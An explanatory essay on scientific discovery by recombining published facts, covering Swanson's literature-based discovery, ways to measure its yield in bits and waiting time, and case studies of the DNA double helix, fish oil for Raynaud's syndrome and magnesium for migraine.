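# Discovery by recombining known facts: how much it yields and what that implies for AI

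## What recombination is and how its yield can be counted

Recombination means reaching a new conclusion by combining facts or methods that were already public, without any new measurement or new basic theory. For example, a doctor might read in one journal that a drug lowers a hormone, and in another that the same hormone makes a certain disease worse. The doctor can then propose the drug for the disease without running an experiment. Nobody knows how many such conclusions could still be drawn from the published record.

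Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began studying this question systematically in 1986 and named the missing conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". The field that followed, literature-based discovery, looks for new hypotheses by searching published papers. Language models have brought the question to a wider public, largely through the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes him asking why systems that had memorised so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery.

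### Observation, theory and recombination

Some discoveries start with a new observation. In 1928, Alexander Fleming saw that a mould was killing bacteria in a culture dish, which he could not have learned by reading. Others start with a theory that introduces new concepts, as Claude Shannon's did in 1948 when it defined "information", until then a vague word, as a measurable quantity.

Swanson's 1988 paper on migraine needed neither. Some researchers had found that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity that crosses the surface of the brain. Others suspected that spreading depression plays a part in migraine. Swanson found eleven indirect connections like this one and predicted that a lack of magnesium might be involved in migraine. According to *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), more than twelve research groups later reported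 either a magnesium deficiency in migraine patients or a good response to supplements.

These sources of discovery overlap. Swanson's argument includes a little theory, because someone had to suppose that dietary magnesium affects the brain, and it had to be tested in patients before anyone could believe it. The periodic table is harder to classify. *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), by the research-software company Elicit, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combinatorial creativity (unfamiliar pairings of known ideas), exploratory creativity (new routes within an existing field of ideas) and transformative creativity (a change to the field itself, which makes new thoughts possible). Elicit classes the periodic table as transformative, but Dmitri Mendeleev built it largely from atomic weights and chemical properties that other chemists had already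 published, so one could as easily call it a recombination that produced a new theory.

A workable rule is to call an idea a recombination if every ingredient (each published fact, method or dataset that the conclusion depends on) was public beforehand, and the proposer measured nothing new and needed no new basic theory. The idea still counts if somebody later had to run an experiment to confirm it.

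### Four ways of combining

Librarians and information scientists worked out much of the classification early. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, listed five forms that hidden public knowledge can take. These include one for each of three kinds of recombination: conclusions nobody has drawn from published premises (linking), the combined weight of many weak tests (pooling), and solutions to analogous problems (transfer).

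Linking is the kind of inference used in the migraine case. One set of papers reports that A affects B, another reports that B affects C, and somebody concludes that A may affect C. The conclusion can be false even if both reports are true, because A may affect B only at doses nobody takes, or may also affect C in the opposite direction by some other route.

Pooling combines many studies of the same question into one estimate, which is more precise because their random errors partly cancel. Suppose ten trials of equal size each find a benefit one standard error above zero. Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero about a third of the time, so each trial is inconclusive. Combining them shrinks the standard error by a factor of √10, which puts the same benefit about 3.2 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero less than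 once in 500 tries, so the ten trials together give a fairly clear answer. This arithmetic assumes that the trials measured the same effect and that nobody withheld trials with disappointing results.

Transfer means using a method known in one field to solve a problem in another. *CHIMERA* (2025), a database of recombinations taken from the abstracts of research papers, calls this "inspiration" and defines it as carrying knowledge from a source to a target. Its other category, "blend", covers combining several concepts into a new one. The database includes only cases where researchers say explicitly what they combined or what inspired them, so it probably misses many others.

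Davies's list has no separate entry for fitting many known constraints together at once. No single pair of facts yields the answer in such cases. Each fact rules out some possibilities, and the answer is whatever remains. James Watson and Francis Crick worked this way when they built their model of the DNA double helix in 1953, although their discovery only partly meets the definition of recombination because some of the measurements they relied on were still unpublished. If there are 1,024 candidates and each of ten independent facts excludes half of those remaining, one is left. Someone who knows only nine of the facts is left with two candidates and may have no way to choose between them.

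### Proposing and checking

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of papers. Swanson and Smalheiser thought the real information explosion was in unnoticed logical connections, not in the volume of print. Elicit puts the number of papers published so far at around 100 million, which makes about five quadrillion pairs, not counting groups of three. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones repeats the economist Paul Romer's observation that the contents of a children's chemistry set allow more distinct combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

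Nearly all of these combinations are worthless, so such numbers measure how many candidates there are to search, not how much knowledge remains undiscovered. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), borrowed from plant breeding to build a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from crossing old ones. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to process an abundance of them.

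It therefore helps to separate proposing a combination, or picking it out as worth attention, from checking whether it is true by a proof, calculation, experiment or trial. Swanson and Smalheiser made this distinction when they said that bringing two literatures together does not prove a link between A and C, and only draws attention to an association that may be worth investigating.

How far recombination can go without new data depends mostly on the check. In mathematics a proof settles the matter, and a result can go from a first idea to established fact without anyone measuring anything. In medicine the same amount of cleverness ends in a hypothesis, and then somebody has to recruit patients. A world with no more experiments would go on gaining theorems. It would also gain a long list of plausible treatments, and have no good way to tell which of them work, except where old trial data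 happened to contain the answer. (Some questions have no answer in the existing record at all, however well one reads it.)

Checking ideas already appears to be a tighter constraint than generating them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Google was involved in both publications and has an interest in the view that ideas have become plentiful, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* agrees that experimental validation remains slow and expensive.

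### Counting in bits

A unit of measurement makes it possible to say how much of the work a proposal does and how much it leaves to the check. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested one. List all the possible outcomes of a search and rank them from worst to best. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the search achieved, and divide by the total. The result is the chance of doing as well by picking at random. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

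optimisation power = −log2 (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target made up of the top two of eight, or one quarter, which is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the target. The logarithm is also convenient when a search proceeds in stages, because the bits can be added instead of multiplying the fractions.

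Suppose that among a million possible pairs of a drug and a disease, say 1,000 drugs and 1,000 diseases, exactly one is an effective treatment that nobody has noticed. Identifying it takes log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. A method for searching the literature produces a list of 100 candidates that includes the right pair. A random list of 100 would include it one time in 10,000, so the method has provided log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Checking the candidates must provide the remaining log2(100), or about 6.6 bits.

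The method has supplied two-thirds of the information needed to find the right candidate, measured in bits, but the remaining third can account for most of the cost. A computer may have produced the list of candidates in an afternoon. If researchers can check a candidate only by running a clinical trial, and they test the candidates one by one in no particular order, they will run about 50 trials on average before they reach the right one.

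Counting backwards from a success can also mislead. If 10,000 teams each drew up a random list of 100 pairs, on average one list would include the right pair, and that team could afterwards claim 13.3 bits for a method that was pure luck. The count is meaningful only if the method produced its list before anyone knew the answer, and if we also count the method's failures.

### What the bits leave out

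Bits don't measure value. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the ranking records which outcomes are better but not by how much. A cream for a mild rash and a cure for a fatal cancer therefore score the same if they were equally rare in the list.

Counting bits also leaves out the resources the search used. Dividing the bits by those resources would include them, but the economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and Yudkowsky, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, agreed that it is "a very naive method". Yudkowsky compared 40 bits for a trillion computer operations with 80 bits for two trillion. The ratio is the same, yet a target of 80 bits is about a trillion times smaller than one of 40.

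The most troublesome omission for recombination concerns the list of candidates, because somebody has to draw it up and there is seldom one right way to do so. The nonprofit Every Cure uses software to score every approved drug against every disease, and its figures of over 4,000 drugs and an estimated 18,500 diseases give about 74 million pairs. The *MATRIX* programme description from ARPA-H, the US health-research agency behind the same project, mentions 3,000 drugs and 9,000 diseases that lack a treatment, which gives 27 million. The table shows how a list of 100 pairs containing one right pair would score against each total, and against a list of 1,000 pairs that a specialist might consider plausible from the start.

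| Starting list | Pairs | Bits to single out one pair | Bits supplied by a top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's plausible pairs (hypothetical) | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Worked example | 1 million | 19.9 | 13.3 |
| ARPA-H | 27 million | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Every Cure | 74 million | 26.1 | 19.5 |

The hundred candidates and the treatment could be the same in every row. Anyone can raise the score by padding the list with absurd pairs that no doctor would seriously consider. In a version of this problem that Yudkowsky noticed, people judge how impressive a solution is by comparing it with what already seems obvious to them, not with random noise. For most purposes the specialist's list is the fairer baseline, and it gives by far the lowest score.

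Yudkowsky also conceded that for most real problems nobody can calculate the exact figure, and offered the measure as a standard to reason with. A bit count for a historical discovery is best read as a rough order of magnitude, together with the list it came from.

### Waiting time

A cruder measure is waiting time, which is how long it took someone to combine the necessary facts after the last of them was published. It requires only dates. If the last fact was published in 1950 and someone combined them in 1980, the waiting time is 30 years.

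It is hard to decide which ingredient came last. Crawford (2019), a writer on the history of technology, asked why nobody had invented the bicycle much earlier, since it seems to need no science and Europe had skilled clockmakers centuries before. For a long time inventors tried to build human-powered carriages with four wheels. Karl von Drais made a two-wheeled machine without pedals in 1817, and the familiar chain-driven design reached the market only in 1885. But Crawford also thought that a practical bicycle probably needed small, precise chains and inflatable tyres, and John Dunlop introduced those tyres in 1888. The wait therefore ranges from centuries to nothing, depending on whether it is counted from the clockmakers or from the tyres.

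Crawford later stopped seeing this as a puzzle. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford argued that the delay should be counted only from when an invention is both technically possible and something people will pay for. Some delay after that is normal, because somebody has to have the idea, find the time and work through the failures. Crawford regards the gap of more than fifty years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's as unremarkable.

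For a scientific finding, the equivalent of a market is somebody who wants the answer. Two facts about an obscure beetle may go uncombined for a century because nobody cares, which doesn't show that an opportunity was missed. But a delay of thirty years can be evidence of a missed opportunity if patients were suffering and funded researchers were looking for a treatment. A reader of Crawford's essay complained that the model can be used to explain away any delay, and the complaint has some merit. The solution is to find independent evidence of demand from the time, such as failed trials of other treatments or papers that describe the problem as unsolved.

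Waiting time also depends on the published record, and Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledged that someone may have thought of a connection without publishing it. A more serious limit is that waiting time can't be measured for combinations nobody has made yet, because they have no end date, and those are the combinations that matter for estimating how much is left to find.

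## The double helix: a structure assembled from other people's measurements

James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge in February 1953 by building models and fitting them to facts other people had found. They took no X-ray photographs of DNA themselves. Watson was a young American biologist, and Crick was a physicist still working on a doctorate about the blood protein haemoglobin.

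Chemists already knew how the parts of a single DNA chain were connected. It has a backbone of alternating sugar and phosphate groups, with one of four bases attached to each sugar. Adenine (A) and guanine (G) are large bases with two rings, while thymine (T) and cytosine (C) are smaller and have one. Nobody knew how many chains a molecule contained, which way they ran, whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards, or how the molecule coiled.

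X-ray photographs could not settle this directly. A photograph records how strongly a sample scatters X-rays in each direction but loses the relative timing of the waves, which is needed to calculate the positions of the atoms. DNA fibres also yield less information than good crystals. Doty (2004), in *The DNA Story, Part III*, says that a fibre photograph contains orders of magnitude less information than is needed to place every atom. Model builders supply the missing information from bond lengths and angles known from small molecules, then check whether their model would produce the photograph.

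### Who had the facts

Most of the X-ray evidence came from Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling at King's College London, where Maurice Wilkins had started the DNA work. Franklin's later colleague Aaron Klug went through her notebooks and wrote the fullest account of who knew what. Most of the dates in the table come from *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* (Klug, 2004). Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

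| Ingredient | Who found it | In print | How it reached Watson and Crick |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the links in one chain are made | Brown and Todd | 1952 | Published |
| A equals T in amount, and G equals C | Erwin Chargaff | By 1952 | Chargaff told them in spring 1952 |
| What a helix looks like in an X-ray photograph | Stokes; Cochran, Crick and Vand | Early 1952 | Crick's own work |
| Phosphates on the outside | Franklin, 1951 | April 1953 | Franklin told them |
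| A repeat every 34 Å and a spacing of 3.4 Å | Franklin and Gosling, photograph of May 1952 | April 1953 (3.4 Å in 1938) | Wilkins showed Watson the photograph in early 1953 |
| The crystal symmetry, called C2 | Franklin, by November 1951 | 1953 | A Medical Research Council report, February 1953 |
| Correct chemical forms of the bases | Broomhead (A and G), among others | 1951 for A and G | Jerry Donohue, last week of February 1953 |

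The Medical Research Council funded both laboratories. The King's unit had written the report for one of the Council's committees, and Max Perutz, a committee member and Crick's supervisor, passed it on.

Watson and Crick (1953), in *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*, wrote that their model rested "mainly though not entirely" on published data. Most of the data they used were indeed published, but the unpublished data ruled out a great many structures. In their 1954 paper, they conceded that finding the structure without the data from King's College London would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

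### What each fact ruled out

Their first attempt, in November 1951, took a week and failed. Watson had heard Franklin lecture and misunderstood how much water the fibres contained. The model had three chains, with the phosphates packed in the middle and the bases pointing outwards. Franklin came to see it and asked where the water was. Phosphate groups attract water, so she expected them on the outside. Her argument counted against any structure with phosphates in the middle. Lawrence Bragg, who ran the Cambridge laboratory, then banned the pair from working on DNA, and lifted the ban only when a rival appeared in early 1953.

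Franklin had meanwhile shown that DNA takes two forms, a drier A form and a wetter B form. Her photograph of the B form, now known as Photograph 51, has the X-shaped pattern that a helix produces, which made non-helical structures very unlikely. It also shows that the bases stack 3.4 Å apart and the helix repeats every 34 Å, so there are ten bases to a turn.

The number of chains and their directions still had to be determined. Franklin's density measurements allowed two or three chains. Watson began with two running in the same direction. Each turned once every 68 Å, and they were offset by half a turn, so the structure repeated every 34 Å. Each chain then had 20 units per turn, with a rotation of 360° ÷ 20 = 18° between neighbours, which crowded the sugars together.

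Crick then saw the C2 symmetry in the report, which meant that the molecule looks the same after half a turn about an axis at right angles to its length. A DNA chain has a direction, because the links at its two ends differ, and this rotation reverses it. The molecule can therefore look unchanged only if another chain runs the opposite way. Three chains can't satisfy that condition, so there had to be two. Each now turned once every 34 Å, with 36° between neighbouring nucleotides, and Watson found the backbone much easier to build.

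The bases still had to fit between the two backbones. If each base always faces one fixed partner, which may be another copy of itself, there are ten possible pairing rules for the four bases. A regular backbone needs pairs of equal width, so a large base (A or G) must face a small one (T or C). That leaves two rules: A with T and G with C, or A with C and G with T. The second would require equal amounts of adenine and cytosine, but Chargaff had found equal amounts of adenine and thymine, so only the first rule fits.

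Watson at first paired each base with another of the same kind, using formulas that put some of the hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Weak bonds through those hydrogen atoms hold a pair together, so the error kept him from finding the right pairs. Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, corrected the formulas. Watson then found that A–T and G–C pairs have almost the same shape and fit between the backbones either way round, so any sequence of bases is possible.

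Chargaff's ratios then followed from the pairing, and Klug presents this as a remarkable bonus. But Thomas Hager, Pauling's biographer, writes that the ratios had already led Watson and Crick to start thinking about paired bases. If so, the model's agreement with the ratios is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the ratios helped produce the model.

DNA's structure had few broad alternatives. It could have two or three chains, running in the same or opposite directions, with the bases inside or outside, which makes eight layouts. Multiplying these by the ten pairing rules gives at most 80 combinations, or about six bits of optimisation power. This count leaves out most of the work. Bolinska (2018) points out in *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination* that bond lengths and angles can vary continuously, so the full space of candidates was enormous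 until chemistry narrowed it.

### Pauling's triple helix

Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was a far stronger chemist than Watson or Crick, who were copying his method of building models. He had used it to discover the alpha helix, a coil found in many proteins, which he published in 1951. Pauling turned to DNA in late November 1952 and, according to *The Triple Helix* (Hager, 1995), had a structure in less than a week. The structure had three chains, with the phosphates in the middle.

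Pauling arrived at three chains by a short calculation. He worked out that one unit of the chain (a phosphate, a sugar and a base) occupies about 338 cubic Å, and that the molecule has a cross-section of about 303 square Å. Each unit should therefore account for 338 ÷ 303, or about 1.12 Å, of the molecule's length. Old X-ray photographs showed a spacing of 3.4 Å, about three times as much, so he inferred that three units lay side by side.

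The calculation assumes that the molecule's whole volume is DNA. If a third of it were water, each unit would account for about 507 cubic Å of the volume and 1.67 Å of the length, and the calculation would give two chains. Franklin had measured how much water the fibres absorb, but Pauling didn't have her results. The photographs he used, which William Astbury had taken years earlier, also mixed the A and B forms.

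Bolinska compares finding a structure to Twenty Questions, in which each answer removes some of the possibilities. The comparison fails when a scientist misreads evidence, because the correct structure may then be ruled out, and careful reasoning afterwards won't recover it. This is roughly what happened to Pauling after he settled on three chains. Bolinska also argues that starting from known bond lengths and angles, as the model builders did, was more efficient than starting from photographs. That may be right, but Pauling also started from them, so the method can't explain why he failed and Watson and Crick succeeded.

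Besides lacking data, Pauling made a chemical error. To hold the core together, he gave the phosphates hydrogen atoms that they lose under normal conditions. Without them, the phosphates are negatively charged and repel one another. Watson and Crick checked this in a standard textbook, Pauling's own *General Chemistry*. Pauling had also ignored the base ratios, which Chargaff told him about in 1947, and his co-author Robert Corey had seen the King's photographs in 1952. Hager attributes Pauling's failure to hurry and hubris.

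Pauling had also learned a bad lesson from the alpha helix. He had held the structure back for two years, partly because it appeared to conflict with a 5.1 Å spacing in X-ray photographs. The spacing turned out to come from helices coiling around each other. Bragg's group had trusted the same measurement and rejected a structure close to the right one. Pauling became more willing to publish before resolving awkward details, expecting them to be explained later, but those in his DNA structure were not.

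Pauling and Watson were each confident about a model that was wrong. Pauling called his triple helix "a beautiful one", and Watson described his model as "very pretty" in a letter to the biologist Max Delbrück. Unlike Pauling, Watson and Crick had people nearby who knew what was wrong, first Franklin and then Donohue. Pauling's colleagues were enthusiastic when he showed them his work on Christmas Day.

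The best evidence of how much a single fact could help comes from Pauling's own laboratory. Alex Rich, who worked there, heard only that the Cambridge model paired the bases across the middle of the molecule. He woke that night, went to his office and built a rough double helix from the parts he had there.

### How long it took, and how anyone knew it was right

Crick announced the discovery in a Cambridge pub on 28 February 1953, about nine months after Franklin took Photograph 51, two or three weeks after the Medical Research Council report reached Cambridge, and within days of Donohue's correction. Counted from publication, the waiting time is negative, because Franklin and Gosling's paper did not appear until 25 April, in the same issue of *Nature* as the model.

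The new measurements were hard to obtain, and the synthesis followed quickly once they existed. Franklin could not have found them in the existing literature. She had to draw thinner fibres, control their humidity with salt solutions, and discover that most earlier photographs had mixed two forms of DNA.

Two details complicate this. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA*, a re-examination of an earlier two-chain model from Nottingham, reports that Elwyn Beighton in Astbury's laboratory took a clear photograph with the helical cross in 1951, almost a year before Photograph 51. Beighton's photograph did not lead to a structure. Franklin had also presented the C2 symmetry in her 1951 lecture, which Watson attended, but it went unused for 15 months because neither of them had the training to see what it implied. Crick saw the implication, partly because his haemoglobin crystals had the same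 symmetry. Klug remembers Franklin saying that she could have kicked herself for missing it.

The model was persuasive at once, but proving it took much longer and required new data. Some support came immediately from the King's papers. In *The double helix*, Crick (1974) recalled being surprised at how well they supported the model, since he and Watson had not seen them when they drafted their own. In July 1953 Franklin and Gosling showed that two helical chains also fitted their measurements of the A form. Wilkins's group then spent about seven years taking better photographs and refining the model.

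The biochemist Arthur Kornberg published a chemical test in 1961. If the chains run in opposite directions, one has CT wherever the other has AG, so AG and CT should be equally common. If the chains ran in the same direction, AG and TC would be equally common instead. Kornberg's counts fitted the prediction for opposite directions. Klug dates the formal crystallographic proof to 1979, when researchers solved the structure of a short piece of DNA without first guessing a model.

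### How close Franklin was

In their 1953 paper, Watson and Crick thanked Wilkins and Franklin for "the general nature" of their unpublished results. Elkin (2003), in *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix*, calls this one of the greatest understatements in scientific writing and thinks Franklin probably never knew how much the model owed to her data. In a popular version of the story, Watson and Crick stole her data.

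*What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed to the discovery of the structure of DNA* (Cobb and Comfort, 2023) describes Franklin as "an equal member of a quartet" with Wilkins, Watson and Crick, drawing partly on an overlooked letter and an unpublished news article, both from 1953. AP's *Rosalind Franklin's role in DNA discovery gets a new twist* (2023) notes that Cobb and Comfort still accept that Watson and Crick used King's data without permission. IFLScience's *The True Story of Rosalind Franklin Is More Complicated Than You Think* contrasts their view with that of the historian Howard Markel, who blames chauvinism and describes a long campaign to hide her contribution. The two sides disagree mostly about what Franklin knew and how the others treated her, but they agree that her data was essential.

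Franklin's notebooks show fairly precisely how far she had got. By 19 January 1953 she had worked out that the A form has two chains running in opposite directions, and had noted Chargaff's ratios and the correct forms of adenine and guanine. On 24 February, four days before Crick's announcement, she decided that the B form also had two chains. A draft dated 17 March, written before she had seen the Cambridge model, describes two helical chains with the phosphates outside and the bases inside.

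Franklin still had to see that the chains of the B form run in opposite directions and that the bases pair. She had the idea that the two large bases could substitute for each other, as could the two small ones, but Klug calls the step from there to specific pairs a large one. Doty is more sceptical and thinks the King's researchers would not have reached the structure without building models. Franklin was also leaving King's. Elkin reports that John Randall, the head of the unit, made her promise to stop working on DNA and even to stop thinking about it.

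Others might have found the structure. Wilkins was about to return to DNA full time and planned to try building models. According to a first-person account from the King's unit in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, Pauling's laboratory would most likely have found the structure if the unit had never existed. Crick was less sure, since Pauling might never have given up his triple helix without seeing Watson and Crick's structure. But Crick doubted that the discovery could have been delayed by more than two or three years, even though a longer estimate would have made his own work look more important.

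## Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome: linking two medical literatures

In 1986, Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small arteries of the fingers close up in the cold or during emotional stress. Nobody had suggested the treatment in print before. Swanson was not a physician, examined no patients and, unlike Watson and Crick, had no unpublished measurements to draw on, so the case closely fits the definition of recombination.

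### Two sets of papers

Doctors had reported that some Raynaud's patients have unusually viscous (thick) blood, stiff red blood cells and platelets that clump too easily. All of these make it harder for blood to pass through narrow vessels. Other researchers had found that fish oil has roughly the opposite effects. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains, fish oil contains eicosapentaenoic acid (EPA), which makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, fish oil makes red cells more flexible. It also changes how blood vessels react, which matters because a Raynaud's attack is an overreaction of the vessels.

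In 1987 Swanson compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Neither citations nor other bibliographic clues revealed the connection between the two groups. In *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery*, Gordon and Dumais (1998) checked MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers. They counted 560 records from 1983 to 1985 that mentioned Raynaud's, but found no record from before 1986 that mentioned it together with fish oil or EPA.

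It is hard to tell how long the link went unnoticed. Papers from 1983 to 1985 are enough to trace it through blood viscosity, so it may have been only a year or two, but earlier papers on both subjects could make that period much longer.

### The A-B-C procedure

Swanson drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that published knowledge exists apart from what anybody knows, so it can be public and still undiscovered. Swanson and Smalheiser blamed specialisation for leaving such knowledge undiscovered. As a field grows, it splits into smaller ones, so each researcher still follows a manageable number of papers but sees less of the work in neighbouring fields.

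They looked for pairs of literatures that were complementary and noninteractive. Two literatures are complementary if together they support a conclusion that neither supports alone. They are noninteractive if neither cites the other and no other paper cites both. A pair that meets both conditions may contain something useful that nobody has noticed.

In a closed search, the user already suspects that A affects C and wants to know how. Suppose A is magnesium and C is migraine. Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, collected the titles of papers on each and listed every word that appeared in both sets. It then removed about 5,000 words that its makers had judged uninformative. The user went through the remaining words and read the matching titles side by side, looking for a B that might link A to C.

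An open search starts from C alone. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, described one of Swanson's examples in a 1994 essay on Clarivate's website. Someone interested in wasting diseases notices that papers about them often mention growth hormone. They then look for anything that affects growth hormone and find arginine, an amino acid in food. Finally, they check the citation index to see whether other researchers have already connected arginine with wasting diseases.

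Swanson wanted to find pairs of things that no paper had mentioned together, whereas most searches look for papers that mention both. In *Response* (1989), a letter to an information-science journal, he argued that if many papers cite both literatures, somebody has almost certainly noticed the connection already. His method was to make many guesses and discard the wrong ones.

### How quickly the candidates multiply

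Suppose a disease appears in papers with 200 other terms, and each of those appears with 200 more. An open search then has 200 × 200 = 40,000 chains to follow. Many chains end at the same term, so suppose they lead to 10,000 different terms.

The user might keep only things people eat. If those are one term in 50, 200 remain. If half of those already appear in papers about the disease, removing them leaves 100. The program can rank these by how many separate chains lead to each one. Fish oil would rank high because viscosity, red cells and platelets each link it to the disease. The user then reads about the top ten.

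Going from 10,000 candidates to ten is a thousandfold reduction, or about 10 bits of optimisation power if the right answer is still on the list. Restricting the search to food accounts for 5.6 of those bits, checking for earlier papers for 1, and ranking the candidates for 3.3. More than half of the narrowing therefore comes from a person's guess that the answer would be something in the diet, which would have excluded the right answer if it had been a drug.

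*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reports 10.9 million associations among 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms in 12.9 million MEDLINE records. That averages about 193 associations per term, so two hundred neighbours per term is realistic, but the associations are very unevenly spread. The word "blood" appeared in 17.5% of the records. Anything connected with blood is two steps away from a large part of medicine, so Wren concluded that indirect links are easy to find but that it is hard to tell which ones deserve attention.

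Longer chains make this worse. In the example above, one more step would turn 40,000 chains into 8 million. In a letter about Swanson's work, Small and Garfield (1989) suggested that the path between two discoveries may run through several intermediate steps, but they thought the extra hypotheses might be a good thing.

Filters can remove many linking concepts without losing the answer, at least when the answer is already known. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a method that used examples of real relationships to recognise others, and reports a test on migraine and magnesium. Under one ranking rule, filtering reduced the linking concepts from 2,898 to 61 and raised the useful share from 48.5% to 86.9%, but the number of useful concepts fell from 1,405 to 53. Magnesium moved only from second place to first, so the main benefit of filtering in this test was that there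 was less to read.

### Testing fish oil in patients

Doctors at Albany Medical College reported the first trial in 1988, and *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) gave the full results. The doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which oil. The daily dose of fish oil contained 3.96 g of EPA and 2.64 g of a related fatty acid. After 12 weeks, everyone took olive oil for five more weeks. At each visit, the doctors exposed the patients to progressively colder conditions, measured blood pressure and flow in their fingers, and timed how long it took for an attack to begin.

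In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, improved, but those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma, did not. Among the primary patients who had an attack at the first visit, five of 11 on fish oil later got through a cold test without one, compared with one of nine on olive oil. With their hands at 10 °C, the primary patients on fish oil also had finger blood pressure 32 mm Hg higher than those on olive oil.

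In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method. The trial's evidence is encouraging but weak. DiGiacomo and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five in 11 with one in nine. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for such small numbers, gives about 0.16, which means that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. The trial also took many measurements at several temperatures, and some of that many comparisons will look good by chance.

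It is also unclear how much Swanson's paper sped up the discovery. The Albany doctors gave their own physiological reason for the trial, that these fatty acids help blood vessels respond when blood supply is short, so they may have reached the idea without him. If so, his literature search led him to a discovery that was about to be made anyway.

Hardly anyone followed up. Wren searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's about 15 years later and found only five. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with mixed cryoglobulinaemia, a disease of abnormal blood proteins. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) identified 20 randomised trials of complementary treatments, only three of which tested essential fatty acids, the group that includes fish oil.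 A 2023 clinical handbook still relied on a single study to suggest that omega-3 fatty acids may help in primary Raynaud's but not in secondary. When patients need medication, doctors usually start with calcium channel blockers such as nifedipine.

The most famous prediction in the field is therefore still unsettled. Fish oil may help some people with primary Raynaud's, but nobody has run a trial large enough to find out.

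### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's 1988 prediction that magnesium deficiency plays a part in migraine drew far more interest from doctors. In trials published in 1996, Peikert and colleagues found that magnesium supplements reduced the number of attacks, but Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit over placebo. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine, one level below the best-supported drugs.

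The magnesium and migraine prediction was the more successful one but the less original. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, described a 1973 article by a German doctor named Vosgerau, who reported that injecting ten migraine patients with a magnesium compound quickly stopped their attacks. An earlier book on magnesium had made a similar claim in six sentences. Over the next 15 years other papers cited Vosgerau's article only twice, and in 1987 it was the only one in MEDLINE with both "migraine" and "magnesium" in its title.

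Swanson had discussed Vosgerau's article and two other early papers in 1988. The three papers were cited twice in total before then and about 57 times in the following ten years. All but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson, which is good evidence that he revived the subject. He suspected that doctors had ignored the earlier reports because nobody could explain how magnesium would work, and his eleven indirect connections offered possible explanations.

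Somebody had already published the conclusion, in a report that included patients, but almost nobody had noticed. Swanson added reasons to take it seriously. Using literature search to find support for neglected reports may be more promising than using it to look for brand-new pairs, because a neglected report sometimes comes with a little evidence from patients.

Swanson tried to find more cases by pairing diseases and substances at random. He took 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substance names from medical subject headings, which make about 304 million possible pairs. In a pilot test of 846 pairs, he found no papers for 789 (93%). Gaps in the literature are so common that a gap is no sign of a missed opportunity, since there is no reason to study most pairs together.

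### Getting a computer to find it again

Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay published the first independent replication in 1996. According to Gordon and Dumais, Gordon and Lindsay downloaded the 560 Raynaud's records from 1983 to 1985 and counted how often each word and two-word phrase appeared. "Blood" ranked near the top. They then repeated the count on only the records that mentioned both blood and Raynaud's and arrived at "blood viscosity", which leads to fish oil.

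The program did the counting, but a person had to choose which words to follow. Near the top of such lists, "blood" appears alongside words like "finger", "skin" and "syndrome". Gordon and Lindsay had also taken their disease and date range from Swanson, and they knew the search was supposed to lead to fish oil. They intended the program to help a medical researcher, who would have to make these choices without knowing the answer.

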